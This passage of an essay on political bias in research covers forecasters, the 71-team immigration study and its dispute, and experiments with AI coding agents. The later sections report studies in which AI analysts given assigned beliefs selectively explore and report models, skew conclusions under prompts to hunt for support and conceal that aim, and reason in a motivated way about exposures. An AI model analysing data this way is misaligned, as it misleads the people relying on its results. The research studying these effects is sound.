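Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with a prior belief. Suppose Republicans start out expecting 1 percentage point more growth than Democrats under a Republican president. If both groups give their prior a weight of one-third, their forecasts differ by a third of a point. For unemployment, where the data are more informative, the weight on the prior might be only a twentieth, and the same initial disagreement would shrink to a twentieth of a point. This fits Gordon and Dahl's finding, reported by Sablik, that economists disagree more on policy questions with less research behind them.

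This design has an advantage over the comparison of elasticities, because the president's party changes while a forecaster's education stays the same. General optimism learned at graduate school would raise forecasts under presidents of either party. But training could still contribute. Kay and colleagues found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, which suggests that they disagreed with Democrats about what tax cuts do. A forecaster trained to expect large benefits from tax cuts would predict more growth under whichever party was likely to pass them, even without any loyalty to that party.

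Republican forecasters were also less accurate under Republican presidents, and Kay and colleagues conclude that partisan optimism made their predictions worse. This is evidence against the beliefs behind the optimism, whatever their origin, but it deserves only moderate weight. The four American recessions between 1990 and 2020 all began under Republican presidents, so anyone more hopeful than average in those years would have made larger errors, and a few recessions provide only a few tests of a belief about tax cuts.

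## Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

Economists who publish different elasticities have often studied different data, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from politics. A *many-analyst study* avoids this problem by giving independent teams the same data and question. In 2018 the social scientists Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited researchers to join one on whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. They recorded each participant's views on immigration policy before the analysis began.

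### The experiment

The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether their government should be responsible for health care, housing, jobs and similar things. Teams of one to three researchers first reproduced a 2014 study in which Brady and Finnigan compared 17 affluent democracies and concluded that immigration didn't affect support for social programmes. The organisers then gave every team five rounds of the survey, from 1985 to 2016, with figures on immigration and national economies, and asked them to extend the study as they saw fit. Everyone who finished became a co-author of the final report whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to be included.

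Participants also said whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half answered 5 or 6. About 8 per cent answered 1 or 2, and nobody answered 0.

The number of teams differs between reports because they cover different stages. *The Reliability of Replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, in which 85 teams tried to reproduce the original study. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) counts 73 teams in the main stage. The public file of comparable estimates covers 71 teams, with 158 researchers and 1,253 regression models, and later analyses use the 71-team figure.

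The organisers converted each result into the change in a person's probability of supporting social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates were below -0.071 and a tenth were above 0.052. Depending on the model, then, such a rise might cut support by 7 percentage points or increase it by 5.

### The 2022 conclusion

Breznau and colleagues reported that no two teams got the same set of numbers or made the same major decisions. They also concluded that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance", which would mean that the researchers' attitudes to immigration explained little of the spread in results.

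In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported a similar result from an earlier study, in which 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, and the analysts' prior beliefs didn't explain the difference. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argued that the results diverged mainly because the research question was unclear, so the teams were not all estimating the same thing.

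The immigration question had some of the same ambiguity. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which gave the task to AI programs, gives a long form of the hypothesis that covers either a larger number of foreigners or a larger increase in that number. Two teams that picked different readings could both be right, because support might fall when many immigrants arrive in a short time but be no lower in countries that have had many immigrants for decades.

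The teams also relied heavily on statistical significance to interpret their results. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the organisers report a correlation of 0.55 between how many of a team's models showed a significant negative effect and whether the team concluded that the hypothesis was right. A modelling choice that moved an estimate just across the significance threshold could therefore change a team's conclusion.

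### A gap between the two camps

The Harvard economist George Borjas noticed in the public data that the researchers' attitudes correlated with their results. Breznau suspected a fluke but changed his mind after he and Borjas tested the correlation together, according to Dolan (2026) in *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), published in *Science Advances*, sorted the teams into three groups. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one had answered 1 or 2. This gave 31 pro-immigration, 31 moderate and nine anti-immigration teams. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, -0.008 for moderate teams and -0.019 for anti-immigration teams.

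These averages are close together compared with the overall spread. The groups differed more at the extremes. Large, significant negative estimates made up 12 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' models and 3 per cent of the pro-immigration teams' models. But the anti-immigration teams submitted only 134 models, so their 12 per cent is about 16 models from at most nine teams.

The gap between the averages is 0.033 if every model counts equally. The regressions in the table instead weight teams equally, regardless of how many models each submitted. The figures come from Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026).

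| What the comparison holds constant | Gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Academic discipline | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Discipline, skills and experience | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Discipline, skills, experience and team size | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| The same, using only the lead author's discipline | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| The same, using every combination of disciplines | 0.080 | 0.032 |

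The main result, in the fourth row, is a gap of 0.085. Its 95 per cent range is about 0.02 to 0.15, so the effect could be small or very large. Comparing the pro-immigration teams with all 40 others avoids relying on the nine teams, and gives a smaller gap of 0.040 with a standard error of 0.016. Attitudes also leave most of the disagreement unexplained, since the main regression accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation in the estimates, even with all the other characteristics included.

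Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory, because the experiment's designers hadn't planned it as a test of ideology. They also point out that participants knew the organisers would see their answers. Some opponents of immigration may have given a moderate answer, which would blur the difference between the groups.

### Controlling for a choice that carries the effect

Breznau worked on both analyses, which reached opposite conclusions from the same experiment. The 2022 regression included each team's attitude to immigration and many features of the team's statistical model, such as the type of regression and the treatment of countries and years. With those features included, attitudes had no significant effect. Borjas and Breznau argue that the features should have been left out, because ideology affects the results by influencing which features researchers choose.

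Suppose, for example, that teams choose between two designs, one of which always gives 0.05 and the other -0.05. Pro-immigration teams choose the first design 80 per cent of the time, and anti-immigration teams choose it 20 per cent of the time. The pro-immigration teams then average 0.03 and the anti-immigration teams -0.03, a gap of 0.06 caused entirely by their attitudes. But a regression that holds the design constant would estimate a gap of zero, because it compares only teams that used the same design, and those teams get identical results.

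In the graduate school example, by contrast, comparing economists from the same school gave the right answer, because the schools, not politics, caused the difference in estimates. If attitudes come first and influence the design, comparing teams with the same design gives the wrong answer. Statisticians call the school a *confounder* and the design a *mediator*. A table of results can look the same in both cases, so an analyst has to know what influenced what. The organisers recorded attitudes before the teams chose their designs, which supports treating design as a mediator.

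This argument is sound, so the 2022 regression couldn't rule out an effect of ideology. But the argument doesn't show that there was one. That would require the gap to appear when the regression leaves out the design.

Borjas and Breznau also looked for the choices responsible. The organisers had recorded 103 decisions that more than one team made, and five of them turned out to matter most in combination:

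- whether to merge the questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a yearly flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to use the 2016 survey

No single modelling decision separated the anti-immigration teams from the pro-immigration teams. Anti-immigration teams measured immigration as a stock in 58 per cent of their models, compared with 50 per cent for pro-immigration teams. The two groups included every country in 24 and 25 per cent of their models, respectively. In a later study, Saltelli, Breznau and two colleagues applied global sensitivity analysis to the experiment and also found that single choices explained little, while interactions between choices explained much more. A team could therefore influence its result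 without making any one decision that looked odd.

The teams used 58 combinations of the five decisions. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination the average estimate of all the models that used it, then compared the combinations the two camps had chosen. The gap between the camps was 0.058, or 68 per cent of the full gap of 0.085. Measuring attitudes by the share of a team's members in each camp lowers the figure to 54 per cent.

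Even the lower figure may be too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so anything else those teams did differently, including chance errors, counts as an effect of the five decisions. Borjas and Breznau also picked those five decisions after looking at the results. Testing the same combinations on new data would show how much of the gap they explain.

Other participants had rated the designs without seeing the results or knowing which teams had produced the designs. On a scale where the average is zero, moderate teams' designs scored 0.35, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' -0.33. Ideology may have led to worse research. But the reviewers had all just reproduced the same conventional study, and Borjas and Breznau accept that the reviewers may have marked down unusual designs, which aren't necessarily wrong.

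### The dispute over discipline

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who had criticised the interpretation of the red-card study, reanalysed the data. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link with ideology was a statistical artefact of three questionable decisions.

Their comment is quoted in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the blog Stats and Society. It starts from the pattern in the table, where the gap is significant only once the regression accounts for discipline. Statisticians call this *suppression*. Auspurg and Brüderl say that it is rare and often means that a model is wrong, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it.

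Suppression can be genuine. Suppose pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams within each of two disciplines. In the first, pro-immigration teams average 0 and anti-immigration teams average -0.08. In the second, they average 0.08 and 0. If nine-tenths of the pro-immigration teams belong to the first discipline and nine-tenths of the anti-immigration teams to the second, the overall averages are 0.008 and -0.008. The overall gap is only 0.016 because most pro-immigration teams belong to the discipline with lower estimates. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* argues that suppression is more common than people expect, and that a weak raw correlation is a poor reason to leave a variable out.

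Borjas and Breznau's reason for including discipline is that it can influence both researchers' politics and their methods. To explain why including it widens the gap, they would also need to show that the disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers tend to get lower estimates for other reasons. Their article doesn't show this, so the objection has some force. But the change from 0.05 to 0.085 is about one standard error of either figure, and if chance produced part of it, little needs explaining.

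The second objection concerns how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. Most teams mixed several disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau created separate categories for different mixtures. A regression with these categories compares each team only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category can't affect the estimated gap.

Suppose a pro-immigration team reports 0.03 and an anti-immigration team in the same category reports -0.05, a gap of 0.08. Another pro-immigration team reports -0.06 and another anti-immigration team reports 0.02, but each is alone in its category, so neither affects the estimated gap. If a coarser coding puts these two teams in the same category, their gap is -0.08 and the overall estimate falls to zero.

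According to Auspurg and Brüderl, a coding error effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and correcting it makes the effect insignificant. In an earlier version of *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, they wrote that the four teams "were excluded". They later changed this to "effectively excluded", which is more accurate because all 1,253 estimates are in the published regression.

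The third objection is that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper. Auspurg and Brüderl report that going back to the 2022 methods also makes the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The reply

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". They add that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small, secondary dataset, and that the comment contains no new evidence to justify correcting their conclusions.

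On the first point, they may well be right about the word "error". Their supplement describes the categories, and the regression treats a team that is alone in its category in the usual way. But if moving four of the 71 teams into broader categories removes the effect, the result is fragile whether or not anyone made a mistake. However, the table's fifth row uses only the lead author's discipline, a much coarser coding, and still shows a significant gap of 0.068. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one exact set of categories, though the row keeps the weighting and the outcome that Auspurg and Brüderl also question.

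The reply's general point about small samples also applies to the critics. With a standard error of 0.031, a true gap of 0.04 would be significant at the 5 per cent level only about a quarter of the time. Failing to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and the blog post goes too far in suggesting that the experiment inadvertently showed no detectable bias. The same calculation also applies to the original result, because an estimate has to exceed about 0.06 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.04, any significant estimate exaggerates it by at least half.

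### 883 models against 84

Both sides tested many specifications. A *multiverse analysis* lists the defensible options for each modelling choice and runs every combination. Three ways to define the outcome, four sets of control variables and two ways of weighting give 24 models. Plotting the estimates from smallest to largest gives a *specification curve*, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson set out in 2020. Marks under the curve usually show which options produced each estimate, so readers can see which choices matter.

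Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models. They varied the definition of the outcome, the measure of attitudes, the controls, the coding of disciplines, and whether to give extra weight to designs that reviewers had rated highly. The effect of ideology was significant at the 10 per cent level in 88.2 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were the original main model and two variants that Borjas and Breznau had presented as robustness checks.

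Both percentages can be correct because they come from different lists of models. The 883 models combine specifications from Borjas and Breznau's tables, where every model gives each team equal weight, so they don't test equal weighting, one of the decisions the critics dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl ran models with and without weights, used other codings of discipline and averaged each team's results into a single figure. Breznau told Dolan that he and Borjas had "modeled nearly every possible alternative model specification". They had modelled a great many, but other researchers could reasonably try more.

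The share of significant models depends on which specifications the analyst chooses to list, even if the data and the disputed choice stay the same. Suppose that, in the example with 24 models, the result is significant with only one of the four sets of controls, and so in 6 models, or 25 per cent. Another analyst includes three slightly different versions of that set instead of one, and all three give significant results. The list grows to 36 models, of which 18, or 50 per cent, are significant. An analyst could raise the share this way without noticing, since adding variants looks like extra care.

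The 883 models also all use the same 71 teams, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. If the nine anti-immigration teams happened to report low estimates for reasons unrelated to immigration, most of the models would show the difference. To allow for this, Simonsohn and his co-authors proposed a shuffling test, like the one Jelveh and colleagues ran on economists' politics, to show how often chance alone produces as many significant models. Borjas and Breznau's article reports no such test.

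The significance threshold was also a choice. In a blog post, *The new rule in economics* (2026), the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman criticises Borjas and Breznau for marking results as significant at 10 per cent, where he considers 5 per cent usual. Several commenters replied that economists have used 10 per cent for decades. Gelman noticed that Auspurg and Brüderl had also used it, and that a table in the authors' reply starred anything below 20 per cent. He doesn't think any threshold should decide whether an effect exists, and would rather the authors said openly that their data are noisy. The main gap of 0.085 has a p-value of 0.008, which is below all of these thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters more for the count of 88.2 per cent.

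A multiverse is most useful here for locating the disagreement. The two sides mostly differ over how to code discipline, whether to weight teams equally and how to construct the outcome, and readers can judge those questions on their merits. Opponents could agree on a list of modelling choices before anyone runs the models. *Pre-Registered Analysis Plan* sets out an adversarial collaboration of this kind on a broader question, whether the variation between researchers' results can be explained at all.

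### How often published results survive

In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas wrote that Auspurg and Brüderl had published checks of more than ten studies and had found none of them robust. They thought this pattern suggested that something other than the evidence was biasing the checks.

Two large projects published in *Nature* in 2026 suggest how often results survive reanalysis. In one, at least five researchers independently reanalysed a claim from each of 100 studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. But 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite. In the other, researchers checked 110 recent articles in economics and political science from journals that require authors to share data and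 code. They could reproduce more than 85 per cent of the claims. When they varied the analysis, 72 per cent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign.

An unbroken record of failed checks is less suspicious than it looks. If 28 per cent of results fail, ten picked at random would all fail about three times in a million, but critics don't pick studies at random. They check results that look doubtful, and a comment that finds nothing wrong is harder to publish. They may also call a study fragile because one important check fails, a stricter standard than the share of estimates that survive. In the study of 110 articles, more experienced teams also found less robustness. The record of failed checks has no bearing on whether the four teams dropped out of the comparison.

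The immigration experiment looks like an unusually difficult case compared with those projects. Its estimates cluster around zero, so a small change in the method can reverse the sign. When an effect is large, reasonable analysts may disagree about its size but seldom about its direction.

### Which answer would a pro-immigration researcher want?

The ideology hypothesis assumes that people who favour immigration hope to find that it increases support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau treat this support as a sign of social cohesion, so a positive estimate counts as good news about immigration. A reader of the Stats and Society post disagreed, noting that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes, and they would welcome a negative estimate.

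If a share q of pro-immigration researchers wants a positive result and the rest want a negative one, and each group shifts its estimates by the same amount e, the average shift is (2q - 1)e. At q = 0.8 this is 0.6e, so a real bias would look 40 per cent smaller than it is. At q = 0.5 it would disappear from the averages. Mixed motives could therefore hide a bias, but they can't easily explain estimates that lean the way the hypothesis predicts. More than four-fifths of the participants were sociologists or political scientists, and probably few were libertarians, so q may have been high. The organisers could have tested this by asking participants about welfare policy as well as immigration.

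They asked participants what they expected to find, which separates prior beliefs from policy preferences better than most studies. About 55 per cent thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes, and 37 per cent expected no effect. These beliefs were barely correlated with attitudes to immigration (-0.08) and didn't predict the results. A team whose members all expected a reduction reported estimates only 0.011 lower than a team in which nobody did (standard error 0.016). If priors influenced the estimates at all, it was probably through what researchers wanted rather than what they expected.

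As with the economists' politics, even a firm correlation would not prove that attitudes were the cause, because nobody assigned the attitudes at random. But researchers can assign opinions to AI analysts, as in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026).

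## AI analysts given opposing beliefs

An AI agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. A researcher can give two copies of an agent the same data and question, and change only a paragraph assigning the agent a belief. Any consistent difference between their results must then come from that paragraph. Studies of human researchers lack this control. In July 2026 Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou reported an experiment of this kind in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

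### A hundred models and one answer

The experiment covered four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare programmes, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria affect body weight. The immigration question used the same surveys that the 71 human teams had analysed. For each question, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 were given the opposite belief. One immigration prompt described a scientist who wants much tougher laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other described a scientist with the opposite views. Both prompts asked for a rigorous analysis without asking for a particular result.

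Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, varying choices such as the measure of immigration, the countries and the statistical method. From the second round on, it had to explain what it would change and why before fitting any models. After the tenth round, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. The researchers kept a record of all 100.

On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards their assigned beliefs. In the immigration study, the pro-immigration agents' average estimate was 0.020 higher than the anti-immigration agents'. Miao and colleagues put the gap among human teams at 0.028 on the same scale, so the agents reproduced 72 per cent of it.

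The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that any link between immigration and attitudes would be a coincidence. There was still a gap between the two camps. One camp might have been closer to the truth in the real data, but the shuffled data contained no real effect of immigration for either to find.

An AI agent checked each final analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. Reviewers then decided whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. A different AI model passed 86 per cent of the analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis, and 78 per cent passed by majority vote. This is a sensible test for errors, but it can't detect selection, because the reviewers saw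 a summary of one model and not the other 99.

### Exploration and selection

In the agents' logs, the two camps' average estimates were almost the same in the first round. The gap between them grew over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different models, then jumped when they chose what to report. Miao and colleagues call the growth *exploration* and the jump *selection*.

During exploration, the pro-immigration agents increasingly favoured choices that gave positive estimates. Measuring immigration as a yearly flow tended to give positive estimates, while measuring it as a stock tended to give negative ones. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using a flow were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using a stock were 0.62 times as high. The prompts didn't include information about which measure would give which answer, but every agent could see the results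 of its earlier rounds.

In one example, two agents with opposite beliefs obtained nearly the same negative estimate but interpreted it differently. Each agent had to plan its next ten models based on its results so far, so its interpretation could influence those models. Similarly, the official rechecked the minimum-wage model only after an unwelcome result.

Two agents with opposing beliefs can report very different results even if they fit the same models, because each can choose which result to report. If 100 estimates follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest about 2.5 below it, so two agents who fitted the same 100 models could report results five standard deviations apart. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' immigration estimates spanned 0.040, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.01. If each agent had fitted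 100 models and always reported the most extreme result in the direction it favoured, the gap would have been about 0.05. The actual gap was 0.020, which suggests that the agents had a milder preference for results that matched their beliefs.

### Stated expectations and instructions to search

In an earlier experiment, beliefs alone had much less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and three datasets, which covered football referees' red cards, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political opinions in the United States. Unlike Miao and colleagues, they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

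The study used five prompts. One was neutral, one said the hypothesis was probably false, and one said the agent was already convinced it was true. The other two told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also told it not to mention this aim in its report.

Moving from the sceptical prompt to the most extreme one raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Whether the analyst expected the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference by comparison. An AI auditor read the full record of each run, so unlike the reviewers in the Miao study, it could see the search as well as the final analysis. It rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the most extreme prompt and 23 per cent of those with the neutral one. Removing the rejected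 runs narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a similar contrast using the immigration data and newer models. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times under each prompt. One prompt opened by describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wants tougher laws. This barely changed the average estimate, from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

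Another prompt told the agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates changed little. Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code mainly changed how it turned estimates into a conclusion. In 10 of the 20 neutral runs, its conclusion quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Only 2 runs did so under the new prompt. A preference can therefore also enter after exploration and selection, when the analyst decides what the estimates mean.

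Several features of the designs might explain why a stated belief mattered more in the Miao experiment:

- **The ten rounds.** Miao's agents had to fit 100 models, while Bertran's could stop whenever they considered the analysis complete. The gap in the Miao experiment was almost absent in the first round, so agents that stopped early would have shown little effect of belief. But Claude Code fitted 53 models in an average neutral run for Alizadeh and colleagues, so a large number of models is probably not enough by itself.
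- **The reminders.** Miao's prompt told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, and to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible. Bertran's optimistic prompt asked for enthusiasm, but also for sound practice and openness about the strength of the evidence.
- **The outcome.** Miao and colleagues compared the one result each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which leaves out selection. They also compared a belief with no belief, so they should expect a smaller gap than between two opposite beliefs. Bertran and colleagues mainly counted verdicts, which can stay the same when an estimate moves.
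- **The freedom to choose the question.** Flows and stocks measure different things, so some of the disagreement about immigration may come from answering different questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues made every agent use the stock measure and a combined score for welfare support.

The reminders and the forced search seem the most likely causes. None of the three teams tested either one separately, though rerunning the Miao experiment without the reminders would take little work.

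### Assigned beliefs and existing ones

An AI agent given a paragraph about a scientist's politics may role-play that scientist, which may include reaching the findings people would expect from them. A person's convictions come from experience and often matter to them, so assigned beliefs and real convictions could affect research differently. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, avoided role-playing by measuring what models already believed.

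Yang asked four models to compare pairs of claims. All four rated alcohol more likely than Covid-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. Each model then analysed artificial medical records in which only the name of the exposure changed. In records where the exposure was harmful, one of the models, GLM-5.2, found harm in every run labelled "alcohol" but in only 12 per cent of those labelled "vaccination".

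This difference may not be a fault, because a Bayesian analyst who starts with good evidence that alcohol causes cancer needs less new evidence to reach that conclusion again. To find out whether the models' beliefs also distorted their analysis, Yang looked at how they treated medical visits and medicines recorded after the exposure, which the correct analysis leaves out. Yang built one set of records in which including them hides a real harm, and another in which including them makes a harmless exposure look harmful.

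The table gives the share of runs whose preferred analysis wrongly included these later measures.

| Model | Hides real harm: alcohol | Hides real harm: vaccination | Creates false harm: alcohol | Creates false harm: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

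Gemini and GLM included later visits more often for vaccination when this hid harm, and more often for alcohol when this made harm appear. A belief that later visits are more relevant to vaccination than to alcohol wouldn't explain this, because it should have led the models to include them more often for vaccination in both sets of records. The only case in which Claude often made the mistake of including later visits was the one where it protected the vaccine. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which is fair because the pattern is strong in two models and slight in a third.

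GPT-5.6 Sol never made the mistake, so the tendency is not inevitable. Clearer instructions also narrowed the gap between the two labels in how often GLM-5.2 found harm, from 88 to 54 percentage points. These instructions defined the effect to estimate and stated that the visits and medicines came after the exposure.

These results make it less likely that the Miao gap comes only from play-acting. They still don't show how much of the disagreement between human researchers comes from their convictions.

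Miao and colleagues' prompts combined a prior belief (immigration reduces support for welfare) with a policy preference (immigration laws should be tougher), and comparing the AI analysts with the human teams can't show which of the two affected the results. Among the human researchers, the belief and the preference were almost unrelated. Miao and colleagues say they labelled a human team "anti-immigration" if it strongly believed the hypothesis, which sorts teams by what they expected. Teams with that label supplied 516 of the 897 analyses they compared. When Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by the laws they wanted, the anti-immigration teams supplied only 134.

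The human gap of 0.028 is therefore mostly between people with different expectations, and Borjas and Breznau found that expectations didn't reliably predict results. Critics also dispute the separate gap between teams with different policy preferences. The 72 per cent figure shows that two gaps are similar in size, but they may have different causes.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a reported result is typical of the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect and someone repeated the same analysis on new data. The *m-value* (short for multiverse value) keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It is the probability that an analysis path, meaning a complete set of analytical choices, would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.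 The formula is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

Suppose a study reports an effect 2.4 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. AI agents supply 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, and 6 of those analyses give a ratio of 2.4 or more. That is 3 per cent, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.06. The result is statistically significant, but few other acceptable analyses would have produced a result as strong.

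Suppose 100 of those analyses used stocks and 1 of them reached 2.4, while the other 100 used flows and 5 of them reached 2.4. The table shows what happens if the agents favour one measure.

| Agents' choice of measure | Share of paths at 2.4 or above | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Half stocks, half flows | 3% | 0.06 |
| Three-quarters flows | 4% | 0.08 |
| Three-quarters stocks | 2% | 0.04 |

Every row uses the same data and reported study. Whether the result falls below 0.05 depends only on how often the agents chose each measure, so an m-value means little unless readers know how the researchers produced the paths.

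To estimate m-values for the immigration study, Miao and colleagues pooled the models from 60 agents, 20 with each of the opposing beliefs and 20 with no stated belief. They call this method the Agentic Bootstrap. Of about 6,000 models, 4,392 passed review, and the whole set cost about $100 to produce. They then compared the 897 analyses from 42 human teams with this set.

They found that 121 of the 897 human analyses (13.5 per cent) had an m-value below 0.05. If people had drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution as the agents, the expected number would be about 45 (5 per cent). Analyses by the same team resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 897 independent analyses would. But even if each team counted as a single random draw, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points. The excess of 8.5 points is about two and a half times that, so chance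 is an unlikely explanation.

Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. They point out that 40 per cent of the statistically significant human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' significant ones. But the excess could also arise if people use a wider range of methods than agents do.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents a set of questions about financial markets that human teams had studied, and found that the agents explored fewer options than people. *AI "Errors"* (2026) compared AI models with 164 human finance teams and found that the models also kept to a narrow set of paths, and that their estimates were systematically shifted on complex tasks.

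A slightly wider spread in the human results could produce an excess of low m-values without anybody selecting results. If both sets of results followed bell curves with the same centre, the human results would need a spread only 31 per cent larger than the agents' for 13.5 per cent of them to have m-values below 0.05. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same curves would put about 5 per cent of the human analyses below 0.01, and the actual figure was 1.8 per cent.

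Miao's instructions may also have narrowed the range, because they named seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) warns that fixed lists of choices can miss real ones and so understate uncertainty. It reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the Bertran experiment didn't fit the standard list used to classify them.

The agents' models were also critiqued and revised before entering the comparison set, while Miao and colleagues describe no such step for the human analyses. One human analysis reported an effect 12.2 times its standard error. Immigration varies only across about 107 combinations of country and year, so a ratio that large may come from treating some 150,000 survey respondents as independent observations of it. That would be a statistical error, not a sign that the team had searched for a result it liked.

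To test whether the choice of AI model mattered, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set with Codex. The two sets agreed on whether an m-value was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human analyses. They disagreed on about 63 analyses, about half as many as the 121 that the original set had flagged. Gao and Xiao found that different families of models consistently prefer different measures, so other models might disagree more.

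Even a perfectly estimated m-value only measures how unusual a result is, so a correct analysis can get a low m-value if most agents make the same mistake. In Yang's vaccination records, GLM-5.2 chose the wrong analysis 72 per cent of the time, and a comparison set built from those runs would make the right answer look unusual. The m-value can also miss bias. In the immigration study, 71 per cent of the agents' models gave negative estimates, so a researcher who hoped for a small negative effect could pick a model that produced one without the result looking unusual.

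A low m-value is a good reason to ask which choices made the result unusual and whether they were good ones. Gao and Xiao propose a procedure that starts by judging the choices. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and another rejects the invalid ones before anybody has seen an estimate. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. They applied this to ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The share of valid specifications that kept the sign of a study's main result ranged from 22 to 100 per cent. The agents can still be wrong about which choices are valid, but the estimates can't influence which ones they reject.

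## A minimum-wage study whose design was fixed in advance

The AI analysts in the immigration experiment moved towards their assigned beliefs by fitting models, looking at the results and choosing what to report. A researcher can give up that choice by fixing the analysis before the data are available. The economist David Neumark did this in May 1997, when he sent a journal a detailed plan for measuring how a rise in the federal minimum wage had affected jobs. He reported the results in *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases* (Neumark, 2001).

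Researchers now call this *pre-registration*, which means publicly recording a study's question and methods, with a date, before the results are known. A *pre-analysis plan* is a detailed version of that record. Neumark's was one of the first in economics, and he wrote it because ordinary research had failed to settle a dispute.

### The quarrel over New Jersey

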